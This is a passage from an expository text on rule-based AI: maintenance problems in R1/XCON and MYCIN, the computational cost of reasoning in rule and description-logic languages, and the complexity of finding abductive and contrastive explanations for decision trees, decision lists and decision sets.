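Suppose there is one unplaced module, one free slot and one free panel. All three rules apply, and the engine fires the panel rule because it matches the most facts. This places the module, so the other two rules no longer apply. Without a free panel, the engine would have fired the slot rule, and without a free slot, the spare rule. The rules work like a decision list with the panel rule first and the spare rule last, but that order is not written in any of them. Someone who read only the spare rule would expect R1 to pack every module loose.

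Suppose an engineer adds the panel rule later. Before the addition, the slot rule placed every module for which there was a slot. Afterwards it fires only when no panel is free, although nobody has changed it. If some modules don't need a panel, the new rule will waste panels on them and may leave none for a module that does. The engineer would not find this fault by rereading the slot rule.

In R1, about 100 rules tested whether a subtask was complete. Each was a more general version of the other rules for its subtask, so it fired only when none of them applied. Other rules controlled the order of subtasks more explicitly. McDermott (1980) gives an example with eight conditions, including the type of module and the number of free slots. Its only action is to switch R1 to the subtask of checking for panel space. A reader has to find the rules for that subtask to learn what happens next.

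### Why the difficulty grows faster than the rules

A set of $n$ rules contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of rules. In principle, any pair could interact. The table combines McDermott's figures with a later count from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Rules | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
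| April 1979 | about 250 | 31,000 |
| September 1979 | about 750 | 281,000 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | about 500 | 125,000 |
| December 1980 | about 850 | 361,000 |
| 1987 | 6,200 | 19,200,000 |

Between the prototype and 1987, the number of rules rose 25-fold and the number of pairs of rules more than 600-fold. About half of the rules changed every year, according to Soloway and colleagues, which means more than eight a day. They report that the program performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change.

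Most pairs of rules never interact, so these numbers exaggerate the difficulty. McDermott analysed the version of R1 that preceded the 1980 rewrite, leaving out the rules that only produced output. For each of the remaining 666 rules, an average of three others could fire immediately afterwards. That makes about 2,000 direct links out of a possible 443,000, or less than half of one per cent. But before changing a rule, a maintainer has to find out which links matter, and the rule's text doesn't list them. A rule can also leave a fact in working memory that affects another rule hundreds of steps later, which a count of immediate successors misses. Automated checks can find some conflicts between rules, but somebody still has to decide which behaviour is right.

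The record of a single case gets longer too. R1 fired an average of 1,056 rules per order in the 50-order test. It could have displayed them one by one, as MYCIN did with its much shorter chains, and each step would have been readable, but few people would have read a thousand steps to find out why a cable was in the wrong place.

### Does modular structure restore understanding?

Defenders of rule-based systems reply that the trouble comes from poor organisation rather than from rules as such. Programmers cope with large programs by dividing them into parts that have little effect on one another, and a rule base can be divided the same way. If engineers could divide 6,200 rules into 100 separate groups of 62, the groups would contain 189,100 pairs of rules, about one per cent of the pairs in the undivided rule base.

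R1 gives this reply some support. Its rules were already grouped by subtask, and McDermott reports that two major additions in 1980 required virtually no change to existing rules. One let R1 configure an incomplete order both with and without the missing parts, and the other let customers impose their own requirements. Digital's new maintenance staff, some of whom had almost no programming experience, could make appropriate changes after about three months of practice with the rule language.

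But a rule base that is easy to extend can still become harder to understand. The rules for customers' requirements changed working memory and then let the ordinary rules continue. Nobody had to edit the ordinary rules, but their behavior now depended on rules outside their group. McDermott also observed that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to make a rule base convoluted and harder for its maintainers to follow.

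Restructuring a rule base seems to make it more transparent. The 1980 rewrite of R1 took about four person-months and cut the program from 750 rules to 500, even though the new version could do more. The team eliminated about 150 rules by removing redundancy, finding more general rules and simplifying the program's strategies. They dropped another 100 that tested whether a subtask was complete, because those tests proved unnecessary. Six months later, R1 had grown to 850 rules. McDermott judged that such rewrites make a program significantly more intelligible, but he expected R1 to need more than one.

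Digital later developed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier, and began writing XCON's successor in it. Soloway and colleagues assessed the successor's potential while Digital was still writing it, so they predicted easier maintenance but did not measure hours saved.

Clancey tried a more thorough separation with MYCIN's rules. The resulting system, NEOMYCIN, kept medical knowledge apart from general rules of strategy, such as considering common causes of a disease before unusual ones. A student could then see the strategy directly instead of inferring it from the order of conditions. Clancey also wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by linking each to a step in the process of infection, such as how the organism enters the body. This is good evidence that structure can make explicit what a flat list of rules leaves implicit,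 but neither Clancey nor McDermott tested whether restructuring the rules helped readers predict the system's behaviour more accurately.

The separation was also slow and incomplete. Working out what the conditions in MYCIN's rules were for took many hours of consultation with the people who wrote them, and a team that had lost those people could not have done it. Some of NEOMYCIN's strategy remained implicit in the order of its strategy rules. These rules made the program consider alternatives at the same level of a diagnosis before more specific ones, and again no rule gave the reason.

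## How does the cost of reasoning rise with what the rules can express?

The time a computer needs to reason with a set of rules often depends less on the number of rules than on what the rule language can express. R1's engine fired about a thousand rules per order without difficulty, even though its maintainers struggled to foresee what a new rule would do. A computer can apply a thousand simple rules about one applicant in a fraction of a second, but seventy rules with variables can have more consequences than it could list in 37,000 years.

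*Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming*, by Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues, surveys how hard it is to reason with different kinds of rules. The table starts with the simplest rules and shows what other features add. The last column gives the worst-case complexity of deciding whether a conclusion follows from the facts and rules.

| Rule language | Example of what it can state | Cost |
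|---|---|---|
| Horn rules without variables | If resident and low income, then eligible | Linear time |
| The same, with "or" in conclusions | If resident, then student or employed | coNP-complete |
| Horn rules with variables (Datalog) | If X is a parent of Y and Y is an ancestor of Z, then X is an ancestor of Z | Polynomial if only the data grow, EXPTIME-complete if the rules grow too |
| Horn rules with variables and function symbols | If n is a number, then n + 1 is a number | Undecidable |

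### Simple if-then rules

The simplest kind of forward chaining goes through all the rules repeatedly until a pass adds no new facts. If 1,000 rules form a chain and the engine reads them in reverse order, each pass adds only one fact, so the engine makes about a million checks to derive 1,000 facts.

A better method gives every rule a counter of the conditions that the engine has not yet established. The engine takes facts from a queue one at a time and subtracts one from the counter of every rule that has that fact as a condition. When a counter reaches zero, the engine adds the rule's conclusion to the queue, unless it already has it. The method runs as follows for the applicant who is a student and a resident and has a child.

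| Fact taken from the queue | Effect on the counters | New fact |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Low-income rule: 1 → 0 | Low income |
| Resident | Eligibility rule: 2 → 1 | |
| Has a child | Supplement rule: 2 → 1 | |
| Low income | Eligibility rule: 1 → 0 | Eligible |
| Eligible | Supplement rule: 1 → 0 | Supplement |
| Supplement | No rule has this condition | |

The engine made five subtractions, one for each condition in the three rules. It never crosses off the same condition twice, so its running time grows in proportion to the total length of the facts and rules. The chain of 1,000 rules now takes about 1,000 subtractions.

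The method works because Horn rules never require a guess. Garg explains in *A Systematic Approach to Algorithms* that if two situations both satisfy a set of Horn rules, so does the situation made up of what they have in common. So a single smallest situation fits the facts and the rules, and the engine only has to build it. The rule "Every resident is a student or employed" lacks this property. It is satisfied if a resident is only a student or only employed, but those two situations have in common only that the person is a resident, which violates the rule.

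### "Or" in conclusions

When a rule's conclusion contains an "or", the engine has to consider each alternative. Dantsin and colleagues give the example of a reviewer reading a paper that is either good or bad. A good paper makes the reviewer happy, a bad one makes the reviewer angry, and the reviewer smokes in either mood. It follows that the reviewer smokes, even though nobody can tell whether the paper is good. The engine has to work through both cases to reach this conclusion.

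Each "or" in the rules can double the number of cases to check. Brachman and Levesque (2005) illustrate this with equations in *The Tradeoff between Expressiveness and Tractability*. Suppose that $x - y = 1$, and that either $x + 2y = 4$ or $3x - y = 7$. Solving the equations gives $y = 1$ in one case and $y = 2$ in the other, so $y$ is positive either way. With two such choices there are four sets of equations to solve, and with $n$ choices there are $2^n$, which is about a billion when $n$ is 30.

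An engine can sometimes avoid this growth. Thirty reviewers with one paper each need only sixty cases, because no reviewer's mood depends on another's. The growth is harder to avoid when a conclusion depends on how the alternatives combine. Suppose each of 30 clerks works either mornings or afternoons, and other rules forbid certain combinations, such as three particular clerks all working mornings. To prove that no roster is possible, a program has to rule out all $2^{30}$ of them. It can rule out many at once, since a ban on one combination of three clerks removes an eighth of the rosters. But the bans overlap, and nobody knows a method that can always tell quickly whether they cover every roster.

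Deciding whether a fact follows from such rules is coNP-complete, so a polynomial-time method would prove that P = NP. Aaronson reports that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that theorists had long regarded as a warm-up for it. P ≠ NP itself remains unproved, so a polynomial-time method for rules with "or" has not been ruled out.

### Variables

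The simplest way for an engine to handle variables is to replace each one with every name in turn and then treat the results as ordinary Horn rules. With 1,000 people, the longer ancestor rule, which has three variables, becomes $1{,}000^3$, or a billion, rules without variables. Good engines avoid most of these by looking only at combinations that match the facts, but the worst case still grows as the number of names raised to the power of the number of variables.

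*Foundations of Databases and Query Languages* (Krötzsch, 2015) distinguishes two ways to measure that growth. Data complexity keeps the rules fixed and lets only the facts grow. If the number of people doubles to 2,000, the ancestor rule has eight times as many instances. These can take much more computation, but the growth is polynomial because the exponent stays at three. Combined complexity lets the rules grow as well. A rule with $v$ variables has $n^v$ instances over $n$ names, so longer rules can raise the exponent. With ten variables and 1,000 people, a rule has $10^{30}$ instances.

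Even deciding whether one rule applies can be hard. For example, a rule can represent a map, with a variable for each country and a condition "X and Y have different colours" for each border. The facts list the six ordered pairs of different colours from red, green and blue. The rule applies exactly when three colours are enough for the map, and deciding that is NP-complete.

With several rules, the cost can be exponential even if there are only two names, 0 and 1. Imagine an odometer with three binary digits and these rules:

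- If it shows x y 0, it will show x y 1.
- If it shows x 0 1, it will show x 1 0.
- If it shows 0 1 1, it will show 1 0 0.

Forward chaining starts from 000 and derives 001, then 010, and so on up to 111. An odometer with 30 digits needs 30 rules and one starting fact, but the engine will derive more than a billion readings from them. An engine that derives a billion facts per second will take about 37,000 years to derive every reading of an odometer with 70 digits.

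Dantsin and colleagues show that no shortcut works in general, even though a person can see at once that this odometer will reach every number. They use this kind of counting to number the steps of a long computation and the computer's memory cells, and add rules for what happens at each step. A short Datalog program can then describe a computation with exponentially many steps. A polynomial algorithm for Datalog would therefore solve every problem in EXPTIME in polynomial time, which has been proved impossible. Unlike the difficulty of "or", this result does not depend on whether P equals NP. It also holds for programs with a single rule and no facts, although that rule may be very long.

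Data complexity is usually the better guide for a benefits agency, because the agency may gain a million claimants in a year but won't write a rule with fifty variables. Combined complexity matters more for a tool that has to handle any rules a customer or another program supplies. Dantsin and colleagues report that limiting the number of variables narrows the gap between the two measures.

### What recursion adds

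The longer ancestor rule is recursive, because it uses "ancestor" to define "ancestor". Without recursion, an author could write separate rules for grandparents, great-grandparents and so on, but any finite list would stop at some generation. The recursive rule covers any number of generations, though the engine makes more passes for a family tree with 40 generations than for one with four.

According to Dantsin and colleagues, Datalog with "not" but without recursion has the same power as relational algebra, the core of the database language SQL without its totals and groupings. No single relational algebra query can find everyone's ancestors in every possible family tree. Recursion makes such a query possible, and its running time still grows polynomially with the size of the data.

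Even with recursion, plain Datalog cannot define a childless person as someone who has no recorded child, because new facts can add conclusions but never remove them. If its rules may also test whether a given fact is missing from the data, and the data put all the names in order, Datalog can express exactly the questions about the data that a computer can answer in polynomial time. Without the ordering, it cannot even express whether the number of people is odd.

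### Function symbols

Function symbols, which Datalog leaves out, build new names from old ones. With the function symbol "the number after", Dantsin and colleagues need just four rules to define addition and multiplication:

- X + 0 = X.
- If X + Y = Z, then X + (the number after Y) = the number after Z.
- X × 0 = 0.
- If X × Y = U and U + X = Z, then X × (the number after Y) = Z.

An engine that uses Horn rules with function symbols can search for a whole-number solution to any equation built from whole numbers, addition and multiplication. A systematic search will find a solution if one exists, but may run forever if there is none. In 1970 Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can tell, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. So no algorithm can decide, for every set of such rules, whether a given conclusion follows.

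Reasoning with rules that contain function symbols is undecidable in general, but it becomes decidable if no rule depends on itself, directly or through a chain of other rules. The worst-case running time is still at least exponential. Full first-order logic, which allows "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some" in any combination, is undecidable even without function symbols.

### Two languages that differ by one operator

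The steps in the table are large, but even a small change to a language can make reasoning much harder, as Brachman and Levesque showed in 1984 in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*. They studied languages that define concepts, such as "person with a child", by combining simpler ones. The main task in these languages is to decide whether one concept contains another. Concept A contains concept B if everything that fits B must also fit A, so "person" contains "person with a child".

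Their language FL has four operators:

| Operator | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AND | (AND person rich) | A rich person |
| SOME | (SOME child) | Anything with at least one child |
| ALL | (ALL child doctor) | Anything whose children are all doctors, including anything without children |
| RESTR | (RESTR child male) | The relation "male child", in other words "son" |

FL⁻ is the same language without RESTR. It can describe people whose children are all doctors, but not people whose male children are all doctors.

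Containment in FL⁻ is easy to decide. To test whether concept A contains concept B, a program merges nested uses of AND, combines the ALL conditions for each relation into one, and checks that every part of A has a match in B. For example, "person whose children are all doctors" contains "person whose children are all rich doctors", because both require a person and "rich doctors" includes the condition "doctors". The time this takes grows with the square of the length of the descriptions.

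In FL, matching the parts is no longer enough. Suppose a description of someone has two parts:

- Every friend who has a child is rich.
- Every friend whose children are all doctors is rich.

It follows that all this person's friends are rich, although neither part states it. A friend with a child is rich by the condition about friends with children. A friend without children is also rich, because "all of this friend's children are doctors" is true when there are no children. To infer this, a program has to treat friends with and without children as separate cases.

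FL has no operator for "or" or "not", but RESTR can express the effect of both. "Every friend who has a child is rich" means that each friend either has no child or is rich. RESTR can also sort the children by type, such as doctor or lawyer. A friend may or may not have a child of each type, so with $n$ types there can be $2^n$ cases. Brachman and Levesque use this to translate logical formulas into FL, where the presence of a related object of type $p$ stands for "$p$ is true". Any program that decides containment in FL can therefore also decide whether one formula implies another.

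The 1984 paper classifies the problem as coNP-complete. The revised 1985 account states only that it is coNP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in coNP and could be harder. On either account, a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem would imply that P = NP.

Brachman and Levesque call this sudden rise in difficulty a "computational cliff". It is hard to predict where one will occur. They also added two operators that look more powerful than RESTR, one for counting and one for chaining relations. With both, FL⁻ can define "a person with at least two grandchildren", and they report that containment remains tractable.

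### A fundamental trade-off?

Levesque and Brachman (1985) argue in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that every system that reasons automatically and correctly must either limit what it can represent or accept that some questions may take unlimited effort.

Their explanation is that an expressive language mainly lets its users leave open what they do not know. An ordinary database that lists two computer science courses leaves nothing open, so a program can count them. Suppose an official also knows that course 148 or course 149 (or both) belongs to computer science, and that the department's only odd-numbered course is 373, which is already on the list. Course 149 therefore cannot belong to the department, so course 148 must be its third course. Counting the entries would give the wrong answer, two, because finding the third course requires reasoning from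 what the official knows. A map has the same limitation as a database, since it cannot show that a river runs through one of two distant towns without showing which one.

Levesque and Brachman suspect that greater expressiveness makes reasoning harder for people too. They think readers of something like a geography book can handle only a few statements with "or", and that people reason with very incomplete information only when they treat it as a logic puzzle.

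Levesque and Brachman write that no position on the trade-off is best for everything, so the argument does not imply that weak languages are better. They do recommend limiting the language when other programs will rely on the system's answers. They reject relying on faster computers instead, because these only postpone the problem. They also reject setting a time limit, which guarantees an answer but makes the meaning of "unknown" depend on how fast a particular program runs.

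### Who pays for a restricted language?

Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, reply that leaving features out of a language moves the difficulty to its users. Their main target is NIKL, a system for defining and classifying concepts that had been used in several projects. They list everyday concepts that NIKL and similar languages could not define:

- a person who may legally work in the United States, which requires being of working age and either a citizen or a legal immigrant;
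- an unemployed person, which requires "not";
- a person at risk of infection, meaning someone in contact with a person who is infected or is also at risk, which requires recursion.

Users still needed such concepts, so they invented their own ways of storing them. Two medical programs, one explaining digitalis treatments and the other disorders of the body's acid balance, had originally shared some software because they represented causes in the same way. When researchers rewrote the programs in NIKL, which could not express those causes directly, they chose a different workaround for each, and the programs were no longer compatible. NIKL could guarantee correct reasoning about the knowledge it could express, but it could not reason about some of the most important knowledge, which was now stored in these workarounds.

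In the acid-balance program, NIKL could classify fewer than a third of the concepts automatically. The restricted language was only part of the reason, because some of the remaining concepts were natural kinds, like "cat" or "dog", which have no exact definition in any language. Still, the designers seem to have given up a lot of expressive power to speed up an operation that applied to a minority of concepts.

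Doyle and Patil also suggest limiting how often people use a computationally demanding feature instead of banning it. English allows clauses inside clauses, but listeners lose track after three or four levels, so speakers rarely go further. Similarly, a rule language could allow at most five uses of "or", which would produce at most 32 cases. The trade-off remains, but users decide where to use the extra computation.

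### Equal power at different costs

Researchers often compared the expressive power of languages without defining it. Baader (1990), in *A Formal Definition for the Expressive Power of Knowledge Representation Languages*, proposed a definition based on models, which are the possible situations that make a set of statements true. One set of statements expresses another if both allow the same situations, apart from differences in names and any auxiliary concepts the first set adds. Two languages have equal expressive power if each can express every set of statements in the other.

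By this definition, languages with equal expressive power can differ greatly in how hard they are to reason with. Baader compares two versions of a small language that has AND and ALL but not SOME or RESTR. In the first, every definition must be written out in full, and deciding containment takes quadratic time. The second allows concepts to be named and the names used in later definitions, which makes deciding containment coNP-complete. The names add no expressive power, because each one can be replaced with its definition.

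Replacing names with their definitions can make the text enormous, however. Suppose "level 1" means "someone whose parents and teachers are all honest", "level 2" means "someone whose parents and teachers are all level 1", and so on. Each level written out in full is about twice as long as the one before, so 30 short definitions expand into a text that contains the word "honest" about a billion times. The quadratic time is measured against this longer text. Names add succinctness, and Baader concludes that the trade-off is sometimes between tractability and convenience. Programmers face a similar choice when they write rules for people, since readers of the alien meal rules took longer when recurring combinations of conditions had names.

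This result shows that the amount of computation reasoning requires depends on how briefly a language can state things, as well as on what it can state. A simple reading of Levesque and Brachman accounts only for what it can state. The two effects are separate in principle, but adding a feature to a language may produce both.

### Typical cases and worst cases

A worst-case result shows that some inputs are hard, but an office may never meet one. Levesque and Brachman accept this, but argue that whether hard inputs matter depends on who is asking. A mathematician who gives a program an open problem can wait for months and then stop it, but a robot that has to know whether it is raining before it goes out cannot wait. Nobody can guarantee that the robot's questions will be typical, either. Doyle and Patil answer that the robot should be able to interrupt its reasoning program, just as a person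 can press a key to abort a computation. This is a good answer if the robot can act safely without the information.

They also point out that NIKL was usually fast, even though its classification method took exponential time in the worst case. They explain that the worst case arises when every concept has a full definition, and most of NIKL's concepts had none, so the program had little to work out. This weakens NIKL's speed as evidence for richer languages, because a language that could define more concepts would give its reasoner more work.

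Modern SAT solvers are better evidence, because they allow unrestricted use of "or" and "not" and still routinely handle very large practical problems. Formulas from such problems often have a structure that lets a solver learn from one conflict and skip a huge number of other cases.

Size is not a reliable sign of difficulty, though. Suppose 21 claimants each need an appointment and there are 20 slots, each for one person. This is obviously impossible, but Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the form of reasoning behind the standard solvers, needs exponentially more steps to show it as the number of slots grows. A solver that can count would settle the question immediately. If a solver fails on a small rule set, changing the method or rephrasing the question may therefore help more than buying a faster computer.

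### Medical vocabularies

The description logic EL is weak enough to be tractable and strong enough for a large practical task. It has AND and a version of SOME that can specify a type, so it can define appendicitis as an inflammation located in some appendix. It has no ALL, "or" or "not". SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary with more than 300,000 concepts, is written largely in EL and close extensions of it.

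Reasoning in EL stays polynomial even with named definitions, which made the small language with AND and ALL coNP-complete. An EL reasoner can work much like a Datalog engine with a few fixed rules, treating the vocabulary as data. For example, one rule says that if A is a kind of B and B is a kind of C, then A is a kind of C. Because the rules stay the same as the vocabulary grows, reasoning time grows only polynomially.

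Reasoners can classify SNOMED CT within a minute because most pairs of its concepts are unrelated and the program never has to consider them. A polynomial guarantee alone would not be enough, since 300,000 concepts form about 90 billion ordered pairs.

OWL 2, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard language for such vocabularies, includes a restricted version based on EL. The much richer OWL 2 DL also has "or", "not", "all" and counting. In the worst case, even checking a proposed answer in OWL 2 DL can take on the order of $2^{2^n}$ steps, which for $n = 10$ is a number with 309 digits. Real vocabularies rarely come near this, and general reasoners handle many of them well. But a hospital that wants to define "infection of the left or right lung" with a true "or" has to leave EL, and then loses the guarantee that the next edition of its vocabulary will be as quick to process as the last.

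## How hard is it to explain one decision of a rule-based model?

When a benefits office refuses an applicant, the applicant will want to know which facts led to the refusal and what would have to change. Even if the office uses a few readable rules, showing the rule that fired may not be enough, because it can leave out facts the decision depended on or include facts that made no difference. Finding an exact explanation takes extra computation, and the amount depends on the form of the rules. A program can always find one quickly for a single decision tree. For decision lists and decision sets, no method is fast in every case unless P = NP, although solvers running on a laptop have explained decisions made by lists of two thousand rules.

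### Two kinds of explanation

Write $M(e)$ for the outcome that a model $M$ gives to an input $e$. A set of features $A$ is an abductive explanation of that outcome if

$$M(e') = M(e) \text{ for every input } e' \text{ that agrees with } e \text{ on } A.$$

A set of features $C$ is a contrastive explanation if

$$M(e') \neq M(e) \text{ for some input } e' \text{ that differs from } e \text{ only on } C.$$

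Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, illustrate both with a small tree that recognises Cattleya orchids. It tests for fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth, in which each new shoot sprouts from the base of the last. A plant with all four features counts as a Cattleya, and its explanations are:

| Kind | Explanations |
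|---|---|
| Abductive | {sympodial, fragrant} and {sympodial, few leaves, large flowers} |
| Contrastive | {sympodial}, {fragrant, few leaves} and {fragrant, large flowers} |

All five explanations are irreducible, meaning that none is still an explanation if you remove any of its features. An explanation is smallest if no other explanation of the same kind has fewer features. The abductive explanation with three features is irreducible but not smallest, since the other abductive explanation has only two.

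Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise someone could hold the abductive features fixed, change the contrastive ones and alter an outcome that the abductive features were supposed to guarantee. The irreducible abductive explanations are exactly the irreducible sets that contain a feature from every contrastive explanation. "Sympodial" is a contrastive explanation by itself, so both abductive explanations must include it.

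### Why the rule that fired is not enough

Suppose an office uses this decision list:

- If the applicant owns a second home, refuse.
- Otherwise, if the applicant has a child, grant.
- Otherwise refuse.

An applicant with a child and no second home gets the benefit under a rule that tests only for a child. Having a child does not guarantee the benefit, because a parent with a second home is refused. The only abductive explanation (a minimal set of features that guarantees the decision) is therefore having a child and no second home. In a long list of rules, the hundredth fires only if none of the ninety-nine before it does, so its own conditions may be a small part of the reason for the decision.

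Suppose an applicant has a second home and no child. The rule that fired mentions the second home, which is enough to guarantee a refusal. Having no child also guarantees a refusal, but the rule doesn't mention children. If the applicant sells the home and applies again, the office will refuse again.

A rule in a list can also include conditions that an explanation doesn't need. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives a list for a policy like that of the office that accepts pairs of documents, but with only two pairs. One rule grants the benefit to someone who has the first, third and fourth documents but not the second. The third and fourth are a complete pair, so the conditions on the first and second are irrelevant.

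The path an applicant takes through a decision tree never contains too little, because anyone who gives the same answers ends on the same branch. It often contains too much. Consider a tree that grants a benefit to anyone who has a child or is a student:

- Has a child? If yes, grant.
- If no: student? If yes, grant. If no, refuse.

A student without children follows the path "no child, student", although being a student is enough. If there were twenty alternative grounds for the benefit instead of two, the tree would have to test them one after another, and someone who qualified only on the last ground would have a path of twenty conditions, although the last one alone is enough. A better-designed tree would not help, since twenty tests is the fewest any tree for this policy can have.

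In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove that even the smallest tree for a policy can have paths with arbitrarily many unnecessary conditions, and that only a very restricted class of policies has trees without them. They also found unnecessary conditions almost everywhere they looked: in trees from several learning programs, in trees optimised for size, and in the examples textbooks use to show how readable trees are. They point out that in a medical tree, the extra conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

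### Explaining a decision tree

Removing the unnecessary conditions from a path is easy. A program drops one condition and checks whether the remaining ones still conflict with every path to the opposite outcome. If they do, the condition was unnecessary. For the student without children, the program first drops "no child". The only path to a refusal requires "not a student", which conflicts with "student", so "no child" can go. If the program then drops "student", nothing conflicts with the refusal path, so "student" has to stay. According to *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), testing whether a path contains an unnecessary condition takes time that grows with the square of the size of the tree.

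Contrastive explanations of a tree's decision are even easier to find. For each branch that ends in the opposite outcome, the program lists the features on which the applicant differs from that branch. Changing those features would put the applicant on that branch, so the shortest list is a smallest contrastive explanation. A tree with 1,024 branches can have at most 1,023 irreducible contrastive explanations.

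Finding a smallest abductive explanation is much harder. The program can list all the irreducible contrastive explanations, but it then has to choose the fewest features that include at least one from each. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. Removing features one at a time does not solve it, because the program can stop at the three-feature explanation of the orchid, which is irreducible but not the smallest. Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) that finding a smallest explanation is NP-complete for decision trees, so no method will be fast on every tree unless P = NP.

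An irreducible explanation may be good enough for most purposes, but a single decision can have a great many of them. Audemard and colleagues found an image of a handwritten digit for which a decision tree's answer had 482,185,073,664 irreducible abductive explanations. Some used very different pixels, so a program that returns only one explanation gives an incomplete and rather arbitrary account. Audemard and colleagues suggest also reporting which features occur in every explanation and which occur in at least one. For a tree, a program can compute both lists in polynomial time. In the orchid example, sympodial growth occurs in every explanation and all four features occur in at least one.

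Another way to shorten explanations is to accept less than a guarantee. An office might be satisfied with a set of features that leads to the same decision in 95 per cent of the possible cases. But this makes the computation harder, because adding a feature to the set can lower the percentage. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that if the user can choose the percentage, even an irreducible explanation of this kind takes more than polynomial time to find in the worst case, unless P = NP. In one of their examples, a tree with three features gives the same outcome for at least five eighths of all inputs, so the empty set of features meets a threshold of five eighths. The full set meets it too, but no set of two does. A program that starts with all three features and removes them one at a time therefore stops at the full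 set and never finds the empty one.

*Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) shows that even an approximately smallest set of features is hard to find. For example, in a tree with 10,000 features, ten features might be enough to make a decision 75 per cent certain, or at least 9,990 might be needed to make it even 25 per cent certain. No polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell such cases apart as trees grow, unless SAT has an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial.

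Arenas and colleagues also found restrictions that make the problem tractable. One requires each branch of the tree to share only a few features with the rest of the tree. Another, which works for irreducible explanations, requires that changing an answer from "no" to "yes" never turns a grant into a refusal.

### Why decision lists and sets are harder

Finding even an irreducible explanation for a decision list or a decision set is hard in the worst case. The table shows Ordyniak and colleagues' main results for single models.

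| Task | Decision tree | Decision set or list |
|---|---|---|
| Find an irreducible abductive explanation | Polynomial | coNP-hard |
| Find a smallest abductive explanation | NP-hard | coNP-hard |
| Find an irreducible contrastive explanation | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Find a smallest contrastive explanation | Polynomial | NP-hard |

The results for sets and lists hold even if no rule has more than three conditions. The proof starts from a simpler question, whether a model gives every input the same answer. Consider this decision set:

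- Grant if student.
- Grant if not a student and employed.
- Grant if not employed.
- By default, refuse.

These rules never refuse anyone, but you can't tell this from any one rule alone. It is easy to work out with three rules. For arbitrarily large sets of rules with up to three conditions each, deciding whether the rules ever refuse anyone is coNP-complete.

Suppose a fast program could find irreducible abductive explanations. We could then use it to check quickly whether a set of granting rules gives the benefit to everyone, which is a coNP-complete problem. We first apply the rules to an applicant who answers "no" to every question. If they refuse this applicant, the answer is no. If they grant the benefit, we run the program on that decision. When the rules grant the benefit to everyone, the empty set is the only irreducible abductive explanation, because any other set can lose features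 until it is empty. When the rules refuse someone, the empty set is not an explanation, so the program must return at least one feature. The same argument works for contrastive explanations, since the applicant has one only if the rules refuse somebody.

A program can easily check whether a decision tree gives everyone the same answer. It removes any branches with contradictory conditions, then checks whether all the remaining branches end in the same answer.

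Ordyniak and colleagues correctly conclude that a model's structure can matter more for explanation than how simple its rules look, but part of the tree's advantage comes from its length. The office with ten pairs of documents needs a decision set of ten rules or a tree with at least 1,024 branches. An algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the tree may still have to process much more input than one that starts from the ten rules. Converting a decision set into a tree to explain it can just move the exponential work into the conversion.

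### Limits on size that help

Decision sets and lists are tractable to explain if they have few rules, but short rules alone are not enough. If the number of rules stays fixed, the time to find any of the four kinds of explanation grows only polynomially with the number of features. However, the method used in the proof would be impractical to run. Its running time increases with a measure of the model's structure, which the proof can bound only by $3 \cdot 2^{3r}$ for $r$ rules, or more than three billion for ten rules.

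The algorithm for finding the smallest contrastive explanations of a decision list is more practical. It picks a rule with the opposite outcome and changes the features needed to satisfy it. If an earlier rule still fires first, the algorithm tries breaking each of that rule's conditions in turn. With at most $a$ conditions per rule and at most $k$ changes, there are at most $a^k$ combinations to try for each target rule, or 81 for rules with three conditions and explanations with up to four features.

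For a single tree, a program can find a smallest abductive explanation by trying every small set of features. With 50 features and an explanation of at most three features, it needs to check 20,876 sets. The number of sets rises steeply with the size of the explanation, and Ordyniak and colleagues show that this is probably unavoidable. The problem is also tractable for trees in which one of the two outcomes occurs on only a few branches.

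None of this applies to large groups of trees that decide by majority vote, such as the widely used random forests. Even irreducible explanations are hard to find for these groups, no matter how small each tree is.

### Comparison with neural networks

Claims that one type of model is more interpretable than another usually rest on intuition. Barceló and colleagues proposed comparing types by how much computation it takes to answer questions about individual decisions. They chose four questions:

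- Can changing at most $k$ features alter the decision?
- Is there an abductive explanation with at most $k$ features?
- Is a given set of features an abductive explanation?
- If some features are fixed, how many of the possible inputs get a "yes"?

The researchers asked these questions about three types of model with yes-or-no features. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches may merge again, and it never tests the same feature twice on one path. A perceptron adds up the weights of the features that are present and answers "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is a basic neural network in which each layer of such sums feeds into the next.

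| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest abductive explanation | NP-complete | Polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Checking an abductive explanation | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class $\Sigma_2^p$ contains the problems that would be in NP if every NP problem could be solved in a single step, and theorists believe it is larger than NP. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions of an NP problem, and the hardest of these are probably harder than any problem in $\Sigma_2^p$.

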